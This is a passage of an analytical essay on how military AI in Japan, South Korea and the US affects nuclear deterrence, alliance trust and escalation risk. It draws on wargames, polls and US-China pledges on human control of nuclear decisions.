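Japan decided in 2022 to acquire missiles that could hit military targets on an attacker's territory, a capability it calls counterstrike. One of them is an upgraded version of the Type 12, originally an anti-ship missile, with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. Flying that far would take about an hour, and a fast warship could travel 55 kilometres in that time, so the missile needs updated target information during flight. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, explains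 that it can receive these updates by satellite, and warns that an enemy could corrupt or delay the data such weapons depend on.

Japan's forces are behind the United States in using AI to command operations. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the defence ministry studied the war with Iran and concluded that Japan's forces must keep up with the speed of American decision-making. The quickest way to do so would be to buy what the Americans use. *Japan considering US firm Palantir for army command-and-control* (Gökce, 2026) cites a June report in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that the ministry was evaluating Maven, the targeting system made by the American company Palantir.

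By August the evaluation also included Lattice, a system from the American company Anduril that merges data from many sensors into one picture. *Japonia analizează integrarea inteligenței artificiale în procesul de luare a deciziilor*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, says that Japan might use different systems for counterstrike, missile defence and drones. Either company would need access to secret Japanese data, which worries officials in Tokyo. МК's *Токио допустит американский ИИ к военным секретам*, citing the newspaper Nikkei, describes a proposal for a model from the Japanese company Sakana AI to choose which of several foreign systems to use in each situation. This would give Japan more control but add another piece of software that could make the wrong choice.

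Japan's Defence Ministry published its new guidelines, the Defence AI Vision, on 27 November 2026. The 2024 policy had said that "human involvement must be ensured". The new guidelines say that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. The guidelines' five principles include keeping human judgment in decisions and not accepting AI recommendations blindly. UA.News' *Japan publishes AI rules for Self-Defense Forces* reports that Japan does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate outside human control.

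The guidelines are stronger on who is responsible than on how anyone will check the software. Two of their aims also conflict. Japan wants its AI to work with that of its allies, so that each can understand and use the others' results, but it also wants to command independently and avoid relying too much on one supplier. Buying Maven would serve the first aim at the expense of the second. As reported, the document does not settle which system Japan will buy, and none of its principles concerns American nuclear planning.

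American software could also change how China interprets a Japanese strike. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If Japan used Maven in an attack on a DF-26 base, Chinese leaders might doubt that Tokyo had picked the target alone and suspect that the United States had begun to destroy their nuclear forces.

### How allied forces would support a nuclear operation

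Conventional-nuclear integration (CNI) means joint planning in which an ally's conventional forces support US nuclear operations. Yi notes that the term has no settled military definition and each country has applied it differently. Some European members of NATO have aircraft that would carry American nuclear bombs in a war. South Korea has no such aircraft, and Yi fears that without real integration, CNI would amount to the two countries running their forces separately and only sharing information. Japan has no official position on CNI.

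The 2024 US-South Korean guidelines limit Seoul's part to exercises and training, according to War on the Rocks' *The Goldilocks Fallacy*. The main exercise is Iron Mace, which the allies held in Seoul for four days from 29 September 2026. Officers apparently discussed how South Korean conventional forces would support American strategic operations, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US stage tabletop drills on integrating conventional, nuclear capabilities* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung's government holds the exercise behind closed doors, apparently to avoid provoking the North. A North Korean official still called it a rehearsal for a nuclear attack on his country, according to *Pyongyang Sees US-South Korea 'Iron Mace' Drills as Rehearsal for Nuclear War* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

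The plans themselves are secret. An operation might nevertheless go roughly like this:

1. South Korean and American sensors find North Korean nuclear sites, and software ranks them by importance.
2. Planners decide which sites South Korean missiles can destroy and which, if any, would need an American nuclear weapon.
3. South Korean forces attack air defences along an American bomber's route and keep their own troops away from the target.
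4. The US president decides whether to use the weapon, and American forces alone deliver it.
5. South Korean drones and satellites inspect the damage, and planners use the results to choose the next targets.

South Korea has no say in the fourth step, but its data and software could influence the first, second and fifth. Suppose South Korea attacks 20 launchers and destroys 14. Its software recognizes 90 per cent of the wrecks, but also marks one in five of the surviving launchers as destroyed. On average, it would report

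(14 × 0.9) + (6 × 0.2) = 13.8 launchers destroyed

The list of surviving launchers has almost the right total, but it omits about one working launcher, and about one of the six it includes is a wreck. An American planner who chose a nuclear target from that list would have a 23 per cent chance of aiming at a launcher that South Korea had already destroyed. Checking each report against American images would catch some of these errors, if there were time.

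The networks may also come into contact. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that NC3 is due to join a wider Pentagon network, which has a combined version that extends to key allies. This doesn't show that South Korean data will enter nuclear command systems, but engineers will have to decide where to separate the two. Yi's options for putting CNI into practice include a shared command and intelligence system for nuclear information, which would bring them closer together.

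### A strike on launchers that looks like an attack on Kim

North Korea's missile force is an example of entanglement, because many of its newer missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) warns that allied forces could destroy nuclear weapons without meaning to, because nobody outside North Korea could tell which missiles were nuclear-armed until one exploded.

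In a hypothetical crisis, the two Koreas have exchanged artillery fire for several days near their disputed sea border. South Korean software detects eight North Korean launchers leaving their tunnels and classifies them as about to fire. The South Korean president approves a Kill Chain strike on the launchers only. The software matches missiles to launchers and adds a nearby communications relay to the proposed target list, because destroying it would keep other launchers from receiving orders. Officers approve the list in a few minutes, and the missiles hit all nine targets.

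Seoul regards this as a limited strike in self-defence. But two of the launchers had nuclear warheads, and the relay also connected Kim Jong Un's bunker to his missile forces. North Korean commanders have lost contact with the bunker. They know that Seoul has plans to kill their leaders, so they have to work out whether the attack on Kim has begun.

Suppose North Korean commanders start with a 10 per cent chance that an attack on the leadership has begun, or odds of 1 to 9. They then lose contact, which is four times as likely in an attack on the leadership as in a limited strike, so the odds become 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. Next, a radar detects South Korean drones near one of Kim's residences. The drones are looking for more launchers, but the commanders consider this sighting three times as likely in an attack on the leadership, so the odds rise to 12 to 9, or 57 per cent. The figures are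 invented, but they show how two reasonable inferences can make a false conclusion seem more likely than the true one.

A North Korean law of September 2022 makes this especially dangerous. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system for nuclear forces. This need not involve a computer. Garlauskas and colleagues interpret the law as delegating authority to officers, who would already have their orders if Kim could not give them.

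South Korean officers could make the same mistake without AI, but using AI would give them fewer chances to notice it. The software selected the relay for its military value without accounting for how the attack would look from Pyongyang, and the officers had minutes to check nine targets. A rule against striking links to the leadership would help, but South Korea would have to know which links those are, and North Korea keeps that secret.

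Choi worries about an earlier stage, when fear of the three-axis system might lead North Korea to use nuclear weapons before South Korea launched any missiles. In either case, the American president would face a crisis in which the risk of nuclear war was already high, so Seoul's plans to protect itself could make American help less likely.

### What Guardian Tiger III found

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, tested a similar crisis in Guardian Tiger III, an exercise that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded. It concerned limited nuclear attacks, in which an enemy uses a nuclear weapon against a target such as a ship or base but does not destroy cities. More than 100 people from seven countries took part over three days, most of them from governments and armed forces. American players formed three groups, representing the White House, the Pentagon and the military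 headquarters in Korea. Other players represented South Korea, Japan and countries that support the United Nations Command in Korea. Current and former American government experts played North Korea, China and Russia.

The scenario was set in 2032. North Korea had made a limited attack on South Korea's north-western islands, and the fighting had grown beyond what North Korea intended. Each of the four turns included a North Korean nuclear attack.

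| Turn | North Korean nuclear attack | What the allies did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An autonomous torpedo sinks a South Korean warship in international waters | Destroy the Kim family's villa complex at Wonsan with conventional weapons |
| 2 | A thermonuclear warhead explodes over Dokdo, a group of almost uninhabited islets | Continue conventional strikes; the US moves nuclear-capable aircraft, without warheads, to Kunsan |
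| 3 | A very small warhead puts Osan air base out of action | Make a limited conventional and nuclear attack and offer North Korea a last chance to stop |
| 4 | Several tactical warheads hit Kunsan and destroy the aircraft | Attack North Korea's nuclear forces and command system to end the regime |

The last allied attack led to combat with Chinese forces, which were trying to impose a no-fly zone over North Korea. The attack also triggered retaliation that North Korea had ordered in advance, and the exercise ended there. North Korea's targets included missile defences in Alaska, Kadena air base in Japan, Guam, Pearl Harbor and the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Omaha, according to the Washington Examiner's *US is insufficiently prepared for North Korea to use a tactical nuke* (2026).

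The first turn produced the result most relevant to entanglement. The allies chose to answer a nuclear attack with a conventional strike on the villas and said clearly that they were not trying to hit Kim. The North Korean players found this more escalatory than the allies had intended. They would have seen a nuclear strike on a North Korean ship or port as less escalatory and more resolute. The two sides ranked the same actions differently, and software that scored targets by the Americans' ranking would have made the same mistake more quickly.

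American players also hesitated to use nuclear weapons. Lauren Gilbert, who helped to run the Guardian Tiger exercises, said that US participants in all three tended to feel that a nuclear response would only cause further escalation, AFCEA's *Indo-Pacific Experts* reports. In the third exercise, they used nuclear weapons after much debate. Late in the game, the American side was still struggling to decide whether a North Korean action counted as a limited nuclear attack. A South Korean observer could see this hesitation as sensible caution or as evidence for decoupling.

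The exercise can't show how likely a nuclear attack is, because its designers created the conditions for one in every turn. It was also a single game in which Americans guessed at North Korean thinking, and it was not meant to test AI. The finding about the villas is still useful because experienced officials misjudged how an enemy would see a conventional strike, even with half a day to consider each move.

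### North Korea's own military AI

North Korea is unlikely to build a leading AI model because it lacks advanced chips, data and reliable electricity, but it may not need one. In *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the South Korean political scientist Sang-bae Kim writes that the country reportedly uses older server processors, consumer graphics cards and mobile chips to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control drones. In October 2026 it demonstrated small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. Much of the evidence comes from North Korea's own displays, which show that it wants others to believe in these weapons but reveal less about how well they work.

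Russia is a likely source of help for North Korea. Sang-bae Kim cites a sanctions monitoring team's finding that Russia has supplied North Korea with short-range air defences and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. The war in Ukraine has also given North Korea experience of modern drone fighting, and it might send workers to Russia's Yelabuga factory to learn how to mass-produce long-range drones. Records of real drone attacks and jamming could be more valuable to North Korea than Russian software, because it has no other way to collect them. It can download open-source models without anyone's permission, and may learn more through joint research with China.

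Better North Korean jamming and air defence would make Kill Chain harder to carry out. That could ease North Korea's fear of losing its missiles, but it could also leave South Korea with worse data just when its software had to identify launchers.

Garlauskas and colleagues suggest that within the next decade North Korea could hide one nuclear-armed drone in a swarm of ordinary ones. If it sent 100 drones and South Korea shot down 95, the nuclear one would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through. The larger effect might come before any explosion, because South Korean commanders would have to treat every later swarm as a possible nuclear attack.

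### The case for relying on conventional weapons

*Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence* argues for conventional counterforce, which means threatening an enemy's weapons with non-nuclear ones. Recent practice in Korea has instead made US nuclear forces more visible. In 2023 an American ballistic-missile submarine visited a South Korean port for the first time in 40 years, and a nuclear-capable B-52H bomber landed in the country for the first time in the alliance's history.

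The argument is persuasive. A threat to answer the sinking of one ship with a nuclear weapon is hard to believe, and the hesitation in Guardian Tiger III suggests why. It is easier to believe a threat to respond with accurate conventional missiles, which AI could make more effective by finding their targets. Conventional weapons may even be the better choice against some buried bunkers. Garlauskas and colleagues note that a nuclear explosion at ground level could create a tremendous amount of fallout, and that by 2035 South Korea's heavy penetrating missiles might be a more practical way to destroy some of these targets than American nuclear weapons.

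AI can also help without threatening anyone. Choi suggests that accurate AI monitoring of the DMZ could reduce false alerts and check that both sides are keeping to agreements, without the human inspections that often cause political friction.

The difficulty is that the weapons that could replace a nuclear threat are the ones that might frighten North Korea into firing first. Suppose strong conventional forces cut the risk that a war turns nuclear from 6 to 2 per cent, but add a chance, m, that North Korea mistakes a conventional strike for an attack on its leaders and uses nuclear weapons. The total risk is then

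m + (1 − m) × 2%

This stays below the original 6 per cent only if m is less than about 4 per cent. No one knows the real figures, but the comparison shows where the two sides disagree. Supporters of conventional counterforce need to show that the danger of misreading is small, and the best way to reduce it is to choose targets that North Korea would not mistake for its leadership or nuclear command.

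Even then, conventional strength might not reassure South Korea, which could have excellent AI-guided missiles and still ask Washington for the same nuclear promise. Garlauskas and colleagues found that most of the South Korean officials, advisers and civilians they met were far less interested in CNI than in American nuclear retaliation, which they considered essential to preventing further nuclear attacks.

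## How much AI matters beside politics

South Korea has twice tried to build nuclear weapons in secret, starting nearly half a century ago, according to *Breaking Bad* (Cha, 2026). Doubts about the American guarantee are therefore much older than military AI. The claim that AI could weaken the guarantee is easier to judge after seeing how much of these doubts politics and arsenals explain on their own.

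### Doubts that owe little to AI

The US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 describes South Korea as capable of taking the main responsibility for deterring the North, with "critical but more limited U.S. support" (Hersman 2026, *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea*). *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age* (Sohn 2026) points out that the strategy never uses the term "extended deterrence". American officials repeated the nuclear pledge to Japan and South Korea five months later, so the omission did not end the guarantee. But Seoul has argued over single phrases in communiqués since 2006, so it probably noticed the change.

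On 16 August 2026, the day before the main US-South Korean summer exercise began, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" it. He wrote that such exercises were costly and sent a hostile signal to North Korea, whose leader he got on well with. He also complained that South Korea had refused to help denuclearize Iran, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Orders Pentagon To Scale Back Joint Exercises With South Korea* (2026). The exercise ended on 21 August, six days early. A Pentagon official said the allies had cancelled some live training or turned it into simulations but preserved essential readiness, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-South Korea military drills to end early after Trump order, Seoul says*.

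The military damage was probably small, and the Iron Mace exercise on nuclear and conventional forces went ahead in September. The president's reasons were more worrying for Seoul, because he linked South Korea's defence to its help in a different war and to his friendship with its main enemy. This gave South Koreans grounds to think that V in the earlier formula, the value he places on defending them, was lower than they had assumed.

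The North Korean and Chinese arsenals add to doubt about the US guarantee. Hersman writes that North Korea's missiles can reach the continental United States, and that China's build-up feeds a fear that American forces would be "spread too thinly" to deter China, Russia and North Korea at once. Sohn argues that if the United States held back in Europe in the face of Russian nuclear threats, South Korea and Japan might expect it to do the same in Asia.

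APLN's *Strategic Stability and Nuclear Salience* sorts these fears by whether allies doubt American capability or American intentions. Allies who doubt only capability tend to ask for stronger American forces. Those who doubt intentions ask for arrangements that bind the United States to their defense, such as nuclear sharing or the return of American warheads, and start to discuss nuclear weapons of their own. APLN thinks Japan and South Korea have mostly doubted intentions since the first Trump administration.

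AI could increase either doubt. If China could track American submarines, allies would have less confidence in American capability, and faulty warning software would make them less confident that a president would fight. But APLN considers doubt about a president's willingness to fight dominant, and a president can create that doubt with a single social media post.

### What the polls asked

Polls from 2026 give a fair picture of public opinion in both countries. *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026) is an annual survey by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank. Korea JoongAng Daily covers two other South Korean polls, by the East Asia Institute (EAI) and Gallup Korea, in *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) and *Poll finds 65 percent of South Koreans support nuclear armament*. For Japan, The Straits Times' *76% in Japan support upholding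 3 non-nuclear principles* covers a poll by the news agency Kyodo and its member organizations. Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* covers Jiji's own poll, and Sputnik covers one by the broadcaster NHK.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asan | 7–11 February | 1,000 | Would the US use nuclear weapons in response to a North Korean nuclear attack on South Korea? | 59.1% yes |
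| Asan | 7–11 February | 1,000 | Would it do so even at the risk of its own security? | 49.5% yes |
| Asan | 7–11 February | 1,000 | Should South Korea develop nuclear weapons? | 80% for, 14.3% against |
| EAI | 20–21 July | 1,547 | Should South Korea have nuclear weapons if the North Korean nuclear threat persists? | 69.1% for, 19.6% against |
| Gallup Korea | 25–27 August | 1,001 | Should South Korea have nuclear weapons? | 65% for, 30% against |
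| Jiji | January | Not reported | Do you agree with an official who said Japan should possess nuclear weapons? | 16.7% agree, 62.6% disagree |
| Kyodo group | June–July | 3,000 approached | Should Japan uphold the three non-nuclear principles? | 76% yes |
| Kyodo group | June–July | 3,000 approached | Should Japan pursue nuclear sharing with the US? | 77% no |
| NHK | Summer | 1,205 | Should Japan defend the three principles? | 59% yes, 33% no |

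Asan did not ask about AI, and the published accounts of the other polls mention no question about it. These surveys therefore provide no direct evidence that AI has changed anyone's trust in the United States.

The two Asan questions about American retaliation come closest. Confidence falls by 9.6 percentage points when the question adds a risk to the United States. If everyone who said yes with that risk included also said yes without it, about one in six people who believed in the guarantee stopped believing when the risk was added. AI that made nuclear war more likely would increase the same fear, but it would probably change fewer minds because it would only add to a risk people already knew about.

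Support for a South Korean bomb is a poor measure of distrust in Washington. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Asan found that confidence in American nuclear retaliation rose from 48.9 to 59.1 per cent, but support for the bomb also rose, from 76.2 to 80 per cent. In the Gallup poll, 58 per cent of those who saw no danger of war with the North still wanted nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). An older poll reported by The Japan Times (2022) found that threats other than North Korea were among the main reasons for wanting the bomb. Its respondents preferred a South Korean arsenal to American weapons on their soil by 67 to 9 per cent. A jump in support for the bomb after an AI accident would not by itself prove that the accident had damaged trust in Washington.

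Politics does seem to affect South Korean support for acquiring nuclear weapons. In EAI's yearly surveys, support fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent in 2023, after the Washington Declaration promised Seoul closer consultation on nuclear matters, then rose to 71.4 per cent in 2024. But the Asan Institute wrote in 2025 that the declaration had made no discernible difference to the public. Annual surveys can't settle the disagreement, but even on EAI's figures the reassurance did not last.

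The polls provide even less evidence about Trump's August order. Gallup began interviewing nine days after it and found less support for the bomb than EAI had found in July. But EAI worded its question on the assumption that the North Korean threat would persist, which may have raised its figure.

Japanese answers also vary with the question. KEI (2026), reporting a survey that began in August 2025, describes the Japanese public as closely divided on nuclear armament, which is hard to reconcile with Jiji's result five months later. USALI's *Japan's Nuclear Arms Dilemma* reports another Japanese survey, in which some respondents first read that the US alliance might be deteriorating. Nearly 70 per cent of respondents still opposed nuclear armament, and about 87 per cent considered the alliance a critical pillar of national security. If bad news about the alliance itself doesn't persuade most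 Japanese to support nuclear armament, news about AI in nuclear forces seems unlikely to do so.

### What officials and experts think

The people who would take the decision are more cautious than the South Korean public. In early 2024, CSIS surveyed South Korean officials, legislators, academics and business leaders. Cha, who reports the results, found that 34 per cent favoured a South Korean bomb, 13 per cent were unsure and the rest were opposed. But 51 per cent of the opponents would change their minds if the United States abandoned its commitment, for example by withdrawing its ground troops. That would bring support to roughly

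34 + (0.51 × 53) ≈ 61%

A later CSIS survey covered both countries. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of South Korean respondents and nearly 80 per cent of Japanese ones opposed acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure. South Korean supporters mainly wanted the weapons to deal with North Korea, while Japanese supporters worried most about America's long-term commitment. Support in either country could also rise quickly if the other acquired them first, perhaps by more than it would after a cut in American troops.

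AI could also affect Japan indirectly. If an AI failure helped push South Korea to acquire nuclear weapons, Japan might do the same in response to Seoul's decision, whatever Japanese officials thought of the software.

### South Korea's hedge

Nuclear hedging is keeping or building the ability to make nuclear weapons quickly without making them. A government may hedge in case its protector abandons it, and may also hope that the prospect of a bomb will make that protector more attentive.

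At a summit in Gyeongju in October 2025, the United States endorsed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered attack submarines and agreed to support civil uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing. In return, South Korea agreed to lead its own conventional defence and promised to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. In May 2026 it announced a plan for at least three submarines of about 8,000 tonnes. They would run on low-enriched uranium, and the first would enter service in the late 2030s, according to Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026).

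Enrichment matters more for hedging than the submarines do. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, ordinary reactor fuel up to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work starting from natural uranium, but only about 43 starting from 5 per cent fuel. A country with a stock of such fuel therefore has less than a quarter of the work left to do. Reprocessing offers a second path by separating plutonium from spent fuel.

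South Korea has civilian reasons for wanting both technologies, since nuclear power provides nearly a third of its electricity. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, strongly prefers American protection to a South Korean bomb. Hersman thinks the Gyeongju agreement could still make it easier for a later president, in 2030 or after, to build one.

Enrichment plants alone don't give a country nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Hersman warns that the plants would be tempting targets for North Korea. Building a bomb would mean leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which only North Korea has done. It would also bring sanctions on an economy that depends on exports, and probably a ban from the reactor export business, which Hersman values at more than $20 billion a year.

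Fewer South Koreans support the bomb when asked to consider its possible consequences. In the Asan survey, support fell from 80 to 63 per cent when the question mentioned sanctions, to 54.1 per cent when it mentioned building facilities and testing in South Korea, and to 52.2 per cent when it mentioned the possible departure of American troops.

Hedging could also change American minds. In two experiments on South Carolina voters, Kim and Huffmon (2025) found that higher costs of protecting South Korea raised support for a South Korean bomb, though not for ending the guarantee at once. Telling voters about direct threats to the United States also raised support for a South Korean bomb. AI that made the guarantee look riskier might have a similar effect. For now, though, 71 per cent of Americans oppose a South Korean bomb and 58 per cent support the submarines, according to The Korea Daily's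 *US poll on South Korea* (2026).

### Japan's non-nuclear principles

Japan already enriches uranium and owns tens of tonnes of plutonium from its civil programme, so it has long had much of what a state would want to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. Its current debate is about American weapons. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament on 14 October 2026 that Japan still upholds its three non-nuclear principles, but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in the national security documents due for revision by the end of the year. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) adds that her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, had asked in June for a "realistic review" of the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country.

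By November the government was leaning towards an exception for emergencies. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to Katsuya Okada, foreign minister in 2010. Okada said that if Japan's security depended on a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide and then explain its decision to the public. A senior official wants the new documents to state the exception explicitly, according to Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026). The coalition's talks also cover whether Japan should acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

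Supporters such as the former official Nobukatsu Kanehara say the change would strengthen deterrence (*Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China*, The Japan Times, 2026). *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, calls the exception the easiest first step towards a Japanese bomb.

Lu's conclusion doesn't follow from the proposal, which would give Japan no weapons and would openly permit what American ships did quietly during the Cold War. The proposal looks more like an attempt to bind the United States closer, as APLN would expect of an ally that doubts American intentions. It would also raise the risk of entrapment, since a port that receives nuclear-armed ships is a more attractive target. Even some in the ruling party are uneasy. UA.News' *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms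 transfer rules* quotes a former minister who thinks a related change to Japan's arms export rules could do more harm than good.

None of the officials in these accounts gives AI as a reason for changing the policy.

### Could AI break the promise by itself?

AI's share is hard to state as a percentage, as the earlier formula shows. In that formula, a president fights only while the nuclear risk p is below V/C. As before, the invented values are 10 for the ally (V) and 200 for a nuclear strike on American cities (C). Suppose a political quarrel lowers the ally's value to 6 and, separately, an AI fault raises the nuclear risk from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, figures that are also invented.

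| Situation | Limit (V/C) | Nuclear risk (p) | President's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quarrel, no fault | 5% | 2.5% | Fight |
| AI fault only | 5% | 3.5% | Fight |
| Quarrel only | 3% | 2.5% | Fight |
| Quarrel and AI fault | 3% | 3.5% | Stay out |

In the last row, the president would keep the promise if either the quarrel or the fault were removed, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the failure. The quarrel does reduce how much AI has to raise the risk before the president stays out. In a healthy alliance, AI would have to double the risk, from 2.5 to 5 per cent, but after the quarrel an increase of just over half a percentage point would be enough. Conversely, if better warning software cut the risk in the last row by one percentage point, the president would fight despite the quarrel.

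The best argument that AI could weaken the guarantee on its own concerns military capability. If China learned to track US missile submarines, even a president committed to defending Japan could not make up for the loss. A false warning that brought the United States close to launching missiles could also shake a healthy alliance, and it might do so within minutes, whereas governments usually have months to repair a political quarrel. Fear of American tracking software may also account for part of China's build-up, so some of the effect attributed to the rival explanation may be due to AI.

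But the evidence for these possibilities is thin. American missile submarines will probably stay hidden for decades, and how much AI contributes to China's build-up is unknown. The false 2026 report about a Chinese ship was a real AI failure, but it did not involve nuclear forces or either ally.

The argument that politics matters more than AI rests largely on past events. Allies doubted the guarantee before military AI existed, and AI played no part in Trump's decision to cut short an exercise. South Korean experts say that an American withdrawal would change their minds about nuclear weapons. Asan found that trust in the guarantee rose by ten points in a year when armed forces were adopting more AI. Politics also affects how allies would interpret a technical failure. Seoul might forgive a false alarm from a US government it trusted, but see the same mistake by one it distrusted as proof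 that the alliance had become dangerous.

This case has gaps too. Pollsters can't detect fear of AI in nuclear forces if they don't ask about it, and most citizens know little about the software in nuclear command systems. Peacetime opinion is also weak evidence of what a president would do with ten minutes to judge a warning.

On current evidence, politics affects Japanese and South Korean trust in the US guarantee far more than AI does. AI is at most one more reason for doubt among people who already have several. It is much less clear which would matter more to a president's decision in a crisis, when an AI error could have a large effect even if no voter in Seoul or Tokyo had ever heard of the system.

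A survey experiment could test the first of these judgements. Researchers would randomly assign South Korean and Japanese respondents to four groups. Two groups would read that the United States had reaffirmed its commitment, and two that it was withdrawing troops. One group in each pair would also read about a serious AI error in American nuclear warning. If the error lowered trust even among those who read the reassuring news, AI could damage trust on its own. If it lowered trust only among those who read about the withdrawal, AI would be an extra reason for doubt.

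Ordinary polls are too small to show whether AI news has different effects in the two political settings. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point gap between those effects, researchers would need about 780 people in each group, or about 3,100 in each country. A five-point gap would require about 12,500 in each country. Researchers should also ask about entrapment, the fear of being drawn into an ally's war, because an AI scare might make people want more distance from Washington rather than more protection. *East Asia's alliance dilemma* reports signs of both this fear and the fear of abandonment in a June 2023 survey covering Japan, South Korea and three other places.

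An experiment to test the crisis judgement would need American officials or lawmakers as subjects, and would have to vary the reliability of the warning software separately from the value of the ally. The next routine poll won't help much. Asan usually surveys South Koreans in February or March, so its next poll will follow both Trump's August order and September's news of the Chinese ship, and either could cause a fall in trust.

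## What the nuclear powers have agreed without the allies

The presidents of the United States and China discussed human control of AI in November 2024 and again in November 2026. The second time, they also met Russia's president for a summit on nuclear risks. Japan and South Korea took no part in these talks, although some of the weapons in question protect them and others threaten them.

### How the pledges differ

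The widest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, as it did in General Cotton's later promise to the Senate. But the policy does not define "critical", so a classifier that first spots a missile launch could count as critical, or as one of many inputs that officers check.

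In Peru on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the launch order but not the sensors and software that shape it. One reason may be that the two countries use the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China NC3 refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American term also includes warning and planning. A joint pledge about NC3 could therefore have bound the two countries to different things.

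Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American account of what they agreed about AI comes from a television interview that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

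The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions neither weapons nor military decisions. It also presents human control as something Xi urged rather than as something the two sides agreed, although it uses the word "agreed" for a plan to improve relations.

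The Chinese account's omission of weapons is only weak evidence that Bessent was wrong, because the account also left out trade commitments and chip controls, as Reuters' *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes. But nobody can hold China to a statement that only an American official has made.

The table applies the three more specific versions to four situations. The answers are inferences from the wording.

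| Situation | US policy, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer launches a nuclear missile by itself | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Software reports a false attack and the president orders retaliation | Allowed if people took part in assessing the warning | Allowed | Allowed |
| A chatbot's false report leads commanders to send troops to a ship | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed, because people gave the order |
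| Drones choose and attack Chinese missile launchers unaided | Not covered | Not covered | Barred if the attack counts as "major" |

A president could therefore retaliate against a false warning without breaking any of these pledges. Only Bessent's version covers conventional weapons, which matters where conventional and nuclear missiles share a base. However, it requires only that people be "involved", and an officer who spends a few seconds approving a list of targets meets that requirement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

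None of the pledges binds Japan or South Korea. If South Korean software picked the wrong target in a strike on North Korean launchers, no American agreement with China would cover the error.

Trump and Xi had taken a more practical step in Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also established a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House did not define an incident. A channel would help most when one side already suspects its software. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship did not suspect theirs, so they would have had no reason to call Beijing.

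### Russia's position

Russia is a party to neither the 2024 pledge nor the 2026 understanding. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found a broad consensus among Russian experts that people should stay at the centre of decisions on nuclear use. This consensus appears to match Russian military thinking for the near term, but it does not bind the government.

Russia could probably accept the 2024 wording without changing its forces, because even Perimeter leaves the launch to duty officers. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, relayed a South China Morning Post report that Russia, China and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. The declaration they published did not include one.

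### The vote at the United Nations

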